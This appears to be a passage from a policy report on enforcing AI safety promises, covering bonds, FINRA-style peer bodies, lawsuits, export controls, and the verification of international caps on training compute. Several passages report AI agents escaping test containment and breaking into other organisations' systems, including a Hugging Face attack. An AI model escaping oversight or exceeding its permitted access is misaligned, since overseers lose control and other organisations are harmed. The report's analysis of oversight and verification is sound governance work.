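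Exclusion works only if the offender highly values what it loses and those withholding it can tolerate doing so. In the example where the developer doesn't comply, it loses 3 per period after getting caught. Losing access to something worth about another 0.7 per period would be enough to make it comply. AI developers depend on at least four things that others could withhold.

| Benefit | Who could withhold it | Main difficulty |
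|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chipmakers, or governments through export rules | The seller loses a huge customer, and the developer keeps the chips it already has |
| Cloud computing | Cloud providers | Some providers own part of the developer, as Microsoft does of OpenAI |
| Shared security information | Other developers | A careless developer becomes easier to hack |
| Government contracts | Public agencies | Officials may exclude a company for unrelated political reasons |

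Withholding security information is risky, because thieves could steal a careless developer's model and use it against everyone. Developers could still limit detailed incident reports to companies that disclose their own incidents, but urgent warnings should go to everyone.

Government contracts are more promising. An agency can write a safety condition into a contract and can normally end the contract if the supplier breaks the condition. But an agency can also use procurement to punish a developer for being careful. After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons in 2026, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic challenged the decision in court. Excluding a supplier supports a safety rule only if the contract states the rule and someone other than the purchasing agency decides whether the supplier broke it.

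No cloud provider or chipmaker appears to have cut off a frontier developer over a broken safety promise. A provider could at least add a clause to its next contract allowing it to suspend service if an arbitrator finds that the developer broke such a promise. It would then not have to decide in the middle of a scandal whether to turn away its largest customer.

### Peer enforcement

American stockbrokers have disciplined one another for decades under government supervision, through a system that Thomas (2026) describes in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body with a budget of $1.3 billion from industry fees, writes rules for more than 3,000 firms. A broker must belong to it to trade. FINRA can examine its members, fine them, make them repay customers, suspend them or bar them permanently.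 The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal market regulator, approves FINRA's rules. A member that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Thomas wants Congress to create a similar arrangement for AI. The largest developers would have to join an industry body built from the Frontier Model Forum. When he wrote in April, every major American developer except xAI already coordinated on risk through the Forum. If a model scored above a threshold on a test of biological risk, its developer would have to complete further tests before release. If the developer released the model without completing them, the body could suspend it and impose a fine with the force of federal law. Minor rule changes, such as an updated test, could take effect at once, and the supervising agency could reverse them later.

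The main attraction of compulsory membership is that every competitor would face the same rule. Anthropic gave competition as a reason for dropping its pause commitment, and compulsory membership would remove that reason, at least among developers within reach of American law.

AI companies that jointly punish a competitor risk violating antitrust law unless a statute allows it. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to keep a careless rival's model off the market, a court could treat the agreement as a conspiracy. Congress removed most of this difficulty for brokers by writing their self-regulation into law. In *Governing AI Without Agencies*, Gavoor (2026) treats antitrust as the central limit on private governance. He still expects industry bodies to do much of the near-term governing of AI in the United States, because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened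 federal agencies. He suggests that the government strengthen these bodies by linking its purchases to their benchmarks.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing such a body in September, which would test models before release. The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed an American organisation resembling FINRA. Elon Musk suggested that developers, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour unless the companies have to fix what the tests find. A body that only tests models would resemble an auditor, and its members would still have to give it a power over them that they would rather not grant.

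There are also far fewer AI developers than brokers. FINRA can suspend a broker with little effect on the market, but Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members. Suspending one member's best model would send its customers to the companies that voted for the suspension. Members might also excuse a breach so that others will excuse theirs. Thomas answers that a dozen companies are easier to watch than the thousands of brokers among whom the fraudster Bernie Madoff hid, and he proposes independent directors and strong whistleblower protection. His answer deals better with hidden fraud than with biased votes. It would be safer to let companies help write the technical rules but give them no vote on individual cases. The SEC moved in this direction after a scandal in 1994, when it required more varied boards with seats for the public.

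### Bonds and insurance

A developer could also put money at risk before anyone accuses it. Suppose it places a bond of B with a third party and forfeits the money one period after a breach comes to light. With a 0.3 chance of detection and a discount factor of 0.9, the bond adds 0.27B to the expected loss. The developer complies when

8.1 + 0.27B ≥ 10

which requires a bond of about 7.04. A bond of exactly 7 leaves the developer a hundredth of a unit better off cheating, so in practice the bond should be comfortably larger.

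Bonds have an advantage over reputation in a race. In the earlier example, the race reduced the effective discount factor to 0.7 because the winner might no longer need anyone's trust. At a 30 percent chance of detection, the loss of reputation is then worth only 2.1. But a company that wins the race still loses its deposit if it is caught, so the discount factor for the bond stays at 0.9. A bond of about 29 would restore compliance.

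False alarms make bonds much more expensive. Suppose a compliant developer has a chance q per period of a false finding, which costs it both the bond and its good standing for ever. Write V for the value of good standing to a developer that complies, after subtracting the bond it may lose by mistake. The condition becomes

g ≤ (p − q)δ(V + B), where V = (ℓ − qδB) / (1 − δ(1 − q))

The bond has to be about 17 instead of 7 if q is 2 percent, and about 76 if q is 10 percent. At 10 percent, V is negative, so an honest developer would be better off refusing to post the bond. A group that wants companies to risk large sums therefore has to show first that it rarely makes false accusations.

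Someone must also decide when the developer forfeits the bond. The developer and any critic who would receive the money both have a financial stake in that decision. If the rule is to publish a statement by a certain date, the bank holding the money can check the company's website and pay out if the statement isn't there. Deciding whether the monitoring was really on requires an arbitrator with access to the logs, whom both sides should choose when they set up the bond. The money should go to someone with no part in the decision, such as a charity that both sides named at the start. Thomas notes that FINRA faces complaints about a conflict of interest because it spends money from the fines it collects.

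Nobody seems to have tried such a bond on a frontier developer. The size of the bond may be one reason, since a single unit in the example could represent a billion dollars. A smaller bond on a smaller promise, such as publishing an auditor's name on time, would be easier to agree on and would test the procedure.

An insurer can similarly raise its price after a breach, or write a policy that does not pay if the customer turned off a required safeguard. The customer's finance staff then have a reason to ask whether safeguards such as monitoring are on. However, a developer can avoid all of this if insurance is optional, so LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for compulsory liability insurance. An insurer risks its own capital on its judgement, unlike a verifier that the developer pays.

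Thomas doubts that insurers could bear the largest risks. The pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, while a single airliner carries cover of $750 million to $2 billion, and the American government provides a further layer of nuclear insurance. He also argues that cyber insurers failed for decades to make their customers safer, and have recently succeeded mostly by getting them to take basic precautions such as installing updates promptly. That record suggests that insurance could help enforce a simple rule about keeping monitoring on, but is much less likely to help with rules about dangers that nobody yet knows how to measure.

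### Laws written for other purposes

Officials have often acted against AI developers under laws written for other purposes, most commonly consumer protection law. If a company tells the public that it monitors its models and doesn't, officials may be able to sue over the misleading statement even when no law required the monitoring. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) gives two examples, the Federal Trade Commission's actions against DoNotPay and Air AI over unsupported claims about their AI products. (BBB National Programs runs self-regulation schemes and favors expanding them.) On 14 October 2026 the Commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents and safeguards, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

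Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) describes claims of negligence, defective products and deceptive trade practices. The case concerns ChatGPT's effects on users, especially children, and has little to do with safety frameworks. But the Florida Attorney General wants the court to hold Altman personally liable, which would affect the person making decisions much more directly than a fine on the company would.

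California's November lawsuit is closer to a case about a broken safety promise. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. Barmann reports that the state wants money and a court order to stop the risky activities. California's unfair competition law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court may count violations by the number of people misled. If 10,000 people were misled, the maximum would be $25 million, or 25 times what SB 53 allows for one violation.

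Deceptive-practice law is limited as a safety tool because a company that makes no safety promises can't be sued for breaking them. Each successful lawsuit gives other companies a reason to make their safety pages vaguer. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework, though they can still keep its promises modest.

Under US securities law, investors can sue over materially false or misleading statements in an S-1, the document a company files to register shares for sale. Directors and the executives who sign it can be personally liable. In an amended S-1 of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Five days before the filing, METR had published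 its estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

The S-1 gave Anthropic's directors a personal reason to make sure this statement was accurate, but it did not oblige the company to do anything about the threshold. Under securities law, a company can weaken a safeguard as long as it tells investors, and investors who expect to profit from the change have no grounds to sue.

### OpenAI's undertakings to California

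OpenAI made its most detailed enforceable promises to California's Attorney General, who agreed in return not to object to its October 2025 restructuring. He had a say because a nonprofit controlled the company and he supervises charitable assets. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out the promises.

Under the agreement, directors of the new for-profit company may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security issues. A Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can stop a release even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit board. OpenAI must tell the Attorney General before it materially changes the committee's powers, and must give him 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the company's control or mission. He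 can hire experts to review those changes at OpenAI's expense.

OpenAI cannot rewrite these promises on its own, as Anthropic did with its scaling policy, because ending the agreement requires the written consent of both sides. Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court, but it requires no regular audit of safety decisions and sets no penalty for a breach. The state's main leverage is that its consent depended on OpenAI's information being accurate, and that it reserved all its other rights.

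The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had met no resistance, according to Not For Private Gain. A committee that can hold back a release acts before any harm occurs, and executives feel the effects of a delay immediately. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed or why.

The months before the Hugging Face attack are more troubling. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by agents to a test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee. It also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time board members. The coalition opposed the restructuring and tends to read gaps in the record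 unfavourably, but OpenAI could fill those gaps by publishing an account of the committee's role.

It was easy to check whether OpenAI kept its promise to have, within a year, a second director who served only on the nonprofit's board. Not For Private Gain complained in September that OpenAI had not yet named one, and Christiano's appointment then met the requirement with more than six weeks to spare. The promise to consider only the mission cannot be checked this way, because a director who approves a hurried release can always say that the mission required it.

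Attorney General Rob Bonta has so far relied mainly on other powers. At the end of September he served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes as part of a wider investigation of incidents involving its models. His November lawsuit names both the nonprofit and the company, but its first page does not cite the undertakings. That choice makes sense, because the state would need records of directors' discussions to show that they had put profit before the mission, and the undertakings set no fine if it succeeded. They do require OpenAI to give the Attorney General's office timely information about its operations, so if OpenAI withheld details of its incidents, as the lawsuit alleges, the state may have a separate complaint under the agreement.

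### Export controls against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. BBB National Programs attributes the action to cybersecurity concerns about the models. Anthropic could offer them again from 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

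This was the fastest and heaviest of the borrowed powers. California took four months to file a lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack, and a judgment could take years. Anthropic lost its best products immediately, for 19 days. But the government was worried about what the models could do, not about a promise Anthropic had broken. Other developers could learn from the episode that powerful models attract intervention, but not which safeguards would have prevented it.

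### Are borrowed powers arbitrary?

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that California's lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The complaint has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems and California has not sued either company over it. But an official with limited staff has to choose which case to bring first, and OpenAI's incident was arguably the most serious. The Federal Trade Commission sent demands to Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

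Arbitrary enforcement is unfair to the developer and, like false alarms, weakens the rule. Even an enormous penalty gives a developer no reason to comply if the government is equally likely to impose it whether or not the developer complies.

The usual reply is that officials can already use these powers, backed by subpoenas and courts, while dedicated AI laws remain untested or have not taken effect. Waiting for a perfect statute would leave breaches without consequences in the meantime. This reply is persuasive for deceptive-practice law and for OpenAI's undertakings, because both rest on the company's own statements and a judge can reject a weak case. It is much less persuasive for emergency export controls, where no court has to approve the action first and the company may not know what it did wrong. Officials can reduce the problem by naming the promise they think a company broke, explaining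 why they acted against this company first, and sending the same questions to any competitor with a similar incident.

### Choosing a consequence for each type of rule

Whoever writes the rule should also choose the consequence, while nobody yet knows who will break it.

| Type of rule | Consequence to try first | Who decides | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document by a fixed date | A small bond that pays out automatically | The bank holding the bond | A boycott over a short delay |
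| Keep a specific safeguard on | A bond large enough to satisfy the incentive condition | An arbitrator who can read the logs | Forfeiture on the strength of one tip |
| Use "adequate" safeguards | A delay to the release until the company fixes the problem | A board committee, or outside members of an industry body | A large fixed penalty, because honest readers will disagree |
| Tell the truth about safety | A lawsuit under consumer or securities law | A court | Punishing voluntary admissions |
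| Share information about incidents | Loss of access to others' detailed reports | The other members | Withholding urgent warnings |
| Prevent harm too large for anyone to pay for | A power to stop the model before release | A regulator, or a committee with its own staff | Relying on fines or insurance afterwards |

The redrafted monitoring promise from Example Labs contains several of these types of consequence. The company could deposit 10 units and forfeit 1 if it failed to publish the signed statement on the day of release, and the rest if an arbitrator found that the monitoring had been off. If the executive had signed a false statement, the arbitrator could send the file to the Attorney General, who has powers that no private group has.

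## Making a rule hold between governments

California's Attorney General could sue OpenAI without the company's consent, but the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction. Neither the United States nor China accepts it in general. A powerful country can also ignore a ruling. Nicaragua sued the US in 1984 for backing armed rebels and mining its harbours. The US stopped taking part after the court decided that it could hear the case. After losing in 1986, the US vetoed a Security Council resolution that called on it to comply. It later disabled the WTO's appeal court by blocking appointments.

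### Why governments keep treaties anyway

Governments keep many treaties that no court can enforce. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman tried to explain why purely selfish governments would do so in *How International Law Works* (2008). The political scientist Thompson summarises his three mechanisms as reciprocity, the fear that others will stop cooperating in return; retaliation, the fear of punishment; and reputation, the need to look trustworthy to future partners.

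If the US and China agree to cap the size of AI training runs and China exceeds the cap, the US can stop observing it too. This threat is believable because the US would lose little by resuming something it had wanted to do anyway. But this kind of reciprocity fails if the side that cheats expects to get so far ahead that the other's response no longer matters. It also fails if the injured side still wants to keep the rule, because a government that believes larger models would endanger everyone, itself included, gains little by training one in reply.

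Governments can retaliate with sanctions, a ban on chip sales or another form of exclusion, which can hurt a cheat even when reciprocity would not. But governments, like companies, would rather leave the burden of punishing to someone else, and small countries can do little to large ones. Damage to a cheat's reputation puts no burden on other governments, but it works only if they learn of the breach, and a government that thinks its security is at stake may accept a worse reputation.

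All three mechanisms weaken as a treaty gains members. A country that drops a shared rule to punish one cheat harms every member that complied. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, argues that none of the three really applies to some multilateral treaties, such as the one that created that court. Reciprocity works better for a cap between two rivals than for one with 190 members, although a two-country cap leaves everyone else free to train AI models above it.

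### A binding treaty that nobody could check

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 was the first disarmament treaty to ban an entire class of weapons, according to NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. It took effect in 1975 and binds its members, but it set up no body to inspect them. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there and could block an investigation.

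The Soviet government joined the Biological Weapons Convention and expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe them.

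Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments confronted Moscow in May 1990. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official, delivered the draft Soviet denial to the Foreign Ministry. By Alibek's account, the deputy foreign minister told him that he knew none of it was true. President Boris Yeltsin later admitted that an accident at a military laboratory had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, according to the Jamestown Foundation.

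The Soviet Union had broken the treaty for about 14 years before a defector described the programme to the other side. Satellites could photograph the institutes, but equipment for growing anthrax looks much like equipment for making vaccines.

In September 1994 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to negotiate ways to strengthen it (Dando and Whitby, 2025, *The Chemical Weapons Convention as a Model for WMD Elimination*). The resulting draft would have created an organisation whose inspectors could visit declared laboratories and investigate suspicious ones. By early 2001 governments still disagreed about export controls and how far site visits should go (Wikipedia, *Biological Weapons Convention*). That July the US rejected the draft, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat and would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.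 Supporters answered that imperfect inspections would still make cheating riskier. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks.

The American objection had some merit, because a laboratory can switch between permitted and banned work quickly and leave little trace. But the alternative was no inspections, and the convention still has no verification body. According to a later copy of *Biological Weapons Convention*, members have used the convention's complaint procedure only once, in 2022, when Russia made a debunked claim about weapons laboratories in Ukraine.

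### How two rivals counted each other's missiles

The US and the Soviet Union verified their nuclear arms treaties without a neutral judge. START I, which they signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads deployed on 1,600 missiles and bombers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses START I as one of its models for an AI treaty.

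The two governments watched each other by satellite and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. They exchanged the coordinates and site diagrams of their declared weapons, so that each could check them against its own photographs. Their inspectors then counted the weapons on site, in hundreds of inspections over the first few years. The governments also shared data from missile tests. Diplomats from both sides met in a joint commission to argue about anything that looked wrong, but the commission could not overrule either government.

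This worked partly because inspectors at missile bases only had to count objects, not work out what a scientist intended. A few hidden missiles would also hardly change the balance between two countries with thousands of warheads, so the other side had time to notice a breach, complain and, if necessary, build more missiles of its own.

The lack of a judge mattered when the two sides stopped believing each other. In 2019, the US withdrew from another missile treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, accusing Russia of breaking it. Russia denied this, and nobody could settle the question.

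A large AI data centre resembles a missile base because it is expensive, hard to move and visible from space. Research on better AI training methods is more like biology, since a small team can do it in an ordinary building.

### Checking a cap on AI training

Several draft agreements would cap the number of computing operations anyone may use to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a cap. The caps range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, and the highest is ten times the threshold in California's SB 53. Some of the main methods for checking such a cap are much closer to ready than others.

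| Means | What it can establish | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip counts | How many AI chips exist and who owns them | Feasible for new chips; incomplete for chips already sold |
| Data-centre detection | Where large clusters are | Works for large sites that nobody is hiding |
| Inspections | Whether declared chips are present, and whether they are switched off | Ready, if the host lets inspectors in |
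| On-chip mechanisms | What a chip has been calculating | Needs years of development |
| Off-chip devices | Whether a site's data traffic and power use match its declaration | Designs exist; needs development and testing |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether staff know of a secret project | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

Counting new chips is practical because few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produces almost all advanced processors. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner. They expect that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to its owner does not show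 where it is, and Epoch AI had identified the buildings for only 15 percent of the chips, though it had looked only for large sites.

Satellites can find a data centre with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip), because its cooling equipment is unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 chips uses cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the 10,000-chip level, and missed every smaller one. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this single analysis. They also think that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore recommend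 tracking the chips rather than relying on finding secret data centres.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they must find out what the chips are doing. Experts seem to disagree about whether this is possible today. Koopmanschap and Barten consider monitoring of declared sites technically sufficient. But Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computations and would need about five years of serious effort before they could.

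Much of the disagreement comes from what counts as success. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a last resort, cutting the power and continuing to check that it stays off. Inspectors could do that now, but they could not reliably confirm that a running data centre was serving customers and not training a banned model. A treaty that depended on today's methods might have to shut down many useful chips, which would make governments less willing to sign it.

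In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) reports that one set of programs distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power use and network traffic. But the cloud operators involved were cooperating, and nobody has systematically tested such programs against an operator that disguises its work. Ansari also rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. A reliable counter built into each chip might take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough.

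In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues suggest attaching separate devices to existing chips rather than waiting for new ones. Some devices would record data passing between chips, and others would measure power use. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related design that would record traffic between a data centre and the outside world. Each government would have to trust that the other had not tampered with the device. Baker and colleagues also expect cheats to find ways around both on-chip and off-chip methods until researchers make substantial progress.

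Whistleblower programmes need no new technology. Baker and colleagues note that their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. In the Soviet case, defectors revealed what satellites could not, but thousands of people also kept the secret for years. Interviews may work better in AI while the field is small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, so a rival might notice if a few hundred of the best stopped publishing and changed jobs.

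### How long a secret training run takes

Detection is useful only if it leaves time to act. The length of a training run is

T = F / (N × r)

where F is the total number of operations, N is the number of chips and r is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. If it achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ in practice, 100,000 of them together perform 4 × 10¹⁹. A run of 10²⁷ operations then takes 25 million seconds, or about 290 days.

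The other side has to notice, confirm and stop the run within those 290 days. Afterwards it may be too late. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that a model that needed 100,000 chips to train may need only a few to run. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could hardly prove that it had deleted every copy even if it had.

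More chips shorten the run in proportion, and so do better algorithms, because they reach the same capability with fewer operations. Barnett cites estimates of this algorithmic progress that range from 3 times to 60 times a year. The table shows how long it would take to train a model as capable as one that a 10²⁷-operation run produces today.

| Chips | Today | After a year of threefold progress | After a year of sixtyfold progress |
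|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 7.9 years | 2.6 years | 48 days |
| 100,000 | 290 days | 96 days | 5 days |
| 1,000,000 | 29 days | 10 days | 12 hours |

Suppose intelligence agencies have a 20 percent chance of discovering a secret run in any 30 days, and governments need 60 days to stop it. If the run takes 290 days, the agencies have to discover it within the first 230, and the chance of that is about 82 percent. If the run takes 96 days, they have to discover it within 36, and the chance falls to about 24 percent. That is below the 32 percent that was enough to deter cheating in Gan's example, even though the agencies are just as good at detecting runs as before.

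Better algorithms also let a country train the kind of model the cap was meant to prevent without breaking the rule. After a year in which algorithms became three times as efficient, a training run of 3.3 × 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that used to take 10²⁷, and would stay well under a 10²⁷ cap. The cap therefore has to fall over time. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Miotti and Wasil for governments to review their threshold at least once a year in Geneva. With only one review a year, a cap that was right in January would be three times too high by December.

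Scher and colleagues would also ban research that makes training more efficient. The ban would slow the decline in the time available but be far harder to verify than a limit on chips. It would also restrict a great deal of ordinary science, a step they call controversial and "normally a bad idea".

A cheat could also divide a training run among many small sites. A hundred buildings with 1,000 chips each would match the computing power of one large data centre, and satellites would probably miss them all. Training across distant sites wastes some computing power, but Harack and colleagues assume, to be safe, that the loss will become small.

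### What a draft treaty does about suspicion

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which thinks that superintelligent AI built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty is accordingly strict. It bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and puts the US and China in charge of an Executive Council. If one member suspects another, the draft proposes these steps:

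1. The complaining government notifies the suspect, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.
2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the complaining government takes it to the Executive Council and can ask for an inspection. A government with credible evidence can also ask for one at the start.
3. If the US and China both approve, the suspect must open the site within 24 hours. Officials may meanwhile watch it and search vehicles that leave. Both the suspect and the accuser have to accept the inspectors.
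4. If the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up hardware or call for sanctions.
5. As a last resort, members may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities. They must publish their reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the other members promise not to retaliate.

These deadlines are short for diplomacy. The Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaties the draft is modelled on, allows ten days for an explanation. But the draft's deadlines could still be too long for such a low cap, because 10,000 hidden H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in under three days.

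The draft treaty would make hiding chips a breach in itself, so inspectors would not have to catch a banned training run in progress. Members would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it to a monitored site. A cluster of 16 would need about five years to complete a banned run. If a secret site took a year to build, inspectors would have that year to find it. But the treaty would then depend on finding chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect verification to fail there first.

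Withdrawal creates a similar problem. Members must give 12 months' notice before they leave, so a country could announce its departure and finish a dangerous model in a 290-day training run while it was still a member. The draft therefore requires it to hand over or disable its large clusters first, but a government that has already decided to leave may refuse. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built its bomb despite sanctions.

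The last step, an attack, carries the greatest risk because a false alarm under this treaty could start a war, whereas a company wrongly accused may lose customers. Scher and colleagues argue that the threat of force has to be explicit because some governments may underestimate the danger of superintelligence. Even if they are right, an attack should require much stronger evidence than an inspection, but the draft sets the same standard for both, "credible evidence".

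### Secrecy, distrust and unequal power

Armies and intelligence agencies also use AI chips, and they will not want a rival's inspectors at their sites. Barnett warns that governments may refuse to include their military data centres in any count. The draft allows gentler checks at sensitive sites, but these would also make cheating easier there. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have examined, where software could check a rival's records and reveal only whether they complied. Governments would need assurance close to AAL-4, the highest level for company audits, which nobody can yet provide even for a willing company.

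Distrust may prevent an agreement before the engineers finish their work. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, and the Chinese government announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the US government had issued no matching statement when the talks were about to begin. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported in September that each country saw the other as the problem.

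In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) argues that a pact does not need trust, as long as each side is confident that the other is also constrained. START I supports this argument, since its parties distrusted each other enough to count missiles in person. The methods that would provide most of this confidence for AI are years away, but some preparation has begun. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures at the major AI developers asked the US government in July to support tools for pacing AI development. In November, American, Chinese and other researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which discusses how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into claims that each can check.

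Trump and Xi have since agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Such a promise is also among the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of rules on AI weapons even after five years of work, because no army will let a rival examine the software in its drones. A cap on training would be easier to verify, but Trump and Xi have not agreed to one.

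The third objection to the draft treaty is that it treats countries unequally. An inspection needs the consent of both the US and China, so either can block an inspection of itself. The two would have to rely on satellites, spies and the threat to resume training to hold each other to the treaty. Every other country would face inspections it could not veto and, eventually, possible attack. Scher and colleagues defend the arrangement as reflecting who leads in AI, and say the council could admit more members.

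One way to make the US and China more equal in practice would be for each to let the other install switches in its large data centres that could permanently disable the chips. Either side could then answer a breach within minutes, without a vote. But a hacker, a false alarm or a frightened official could also destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of equipment. Majority voting on inspections would be safer and would give smaller countries a say, but the US and China would probably refuse to join a treaty that let others outvote them.

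## Measuring what missing enforcement does to compliance

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention for about 14 years before a defector described the programme to the West. A count of proven breaches in those years would have shown perfect compliance. The same count can easily mislead when applied to AI rules, because a company that nobody checks also has few proven breaches. Treating every company that publishes no evidence as a rule-breaker would also be a mistake.

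Measuring the effect of enforcement requires comparing similar parties with and without it, which hardly anyone has done for AI. Even an accurate compliance rate does not show this effect, because a company may follow an unenforced rule that is easy to follow, or break an enforced one because it misread the text.

### Counting when some breaches are hidden

Start with a list of everyone the rule binds, and fix it before looking at any evidence. Otherwise it is tempting to drop the companies that turn out to be hard to check. Then split the rule into specific acts and sort the companies, for each act, into those shown to comply, those shown to be in breach, and those about which nobody can tell. If the rule binds N companies, C of them demonstrably comply and B demonstrably don't, the compliance rate lies between

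C / N and (N − B) / N

Suppose a rule binds 20 developers. Eight publish convincing evidence that they follow it, outsiders prove that three others break it, and there is no evidence either way about the remaining nine. The compliance rate is between 40 and 85 percent. Reporting that only 40 percent comply would assume that all nine are breaking the rule.

An estimate of the detection probability can narrow the range. If outsiders discover half of all breaches, three known breaches suggest about six in total and a compliance rate of 70 percent. If they discover only 30 percent, there are probably about ten breaches, and the rate is 50 percent. These are rough guesses because there are so few companies, and they depend on knowing what share of breaches outsiders find. A second team can help estimate that share by checking the same companies, as New York State's auditors did with the city's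 law on hiring software.

A researcher should search hard for evidence before recording "no evidence". In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) scored nine companies that sell access to AI models on how they disclose changes after release. When all nine scored zero on a question, the researchers searched manuals, archived pages and the appendices of safety reports for a counterexample. They still found no company that published enough for an outsider to verify that the model it was serving was the one described in its safety report.

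That finding concerns disclosure, since a company may well be serving exactly the model it tested. But companies are partly responsible for the lack of evidence, because six of the nine had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that might discourage outside testing.

### New York City's law on hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test the tools every year for racial and sex bias. Employers must publish a summary of the results and notify applicants that they use the tool. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 a day, but the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, has relied mainly on complaints to find violations.

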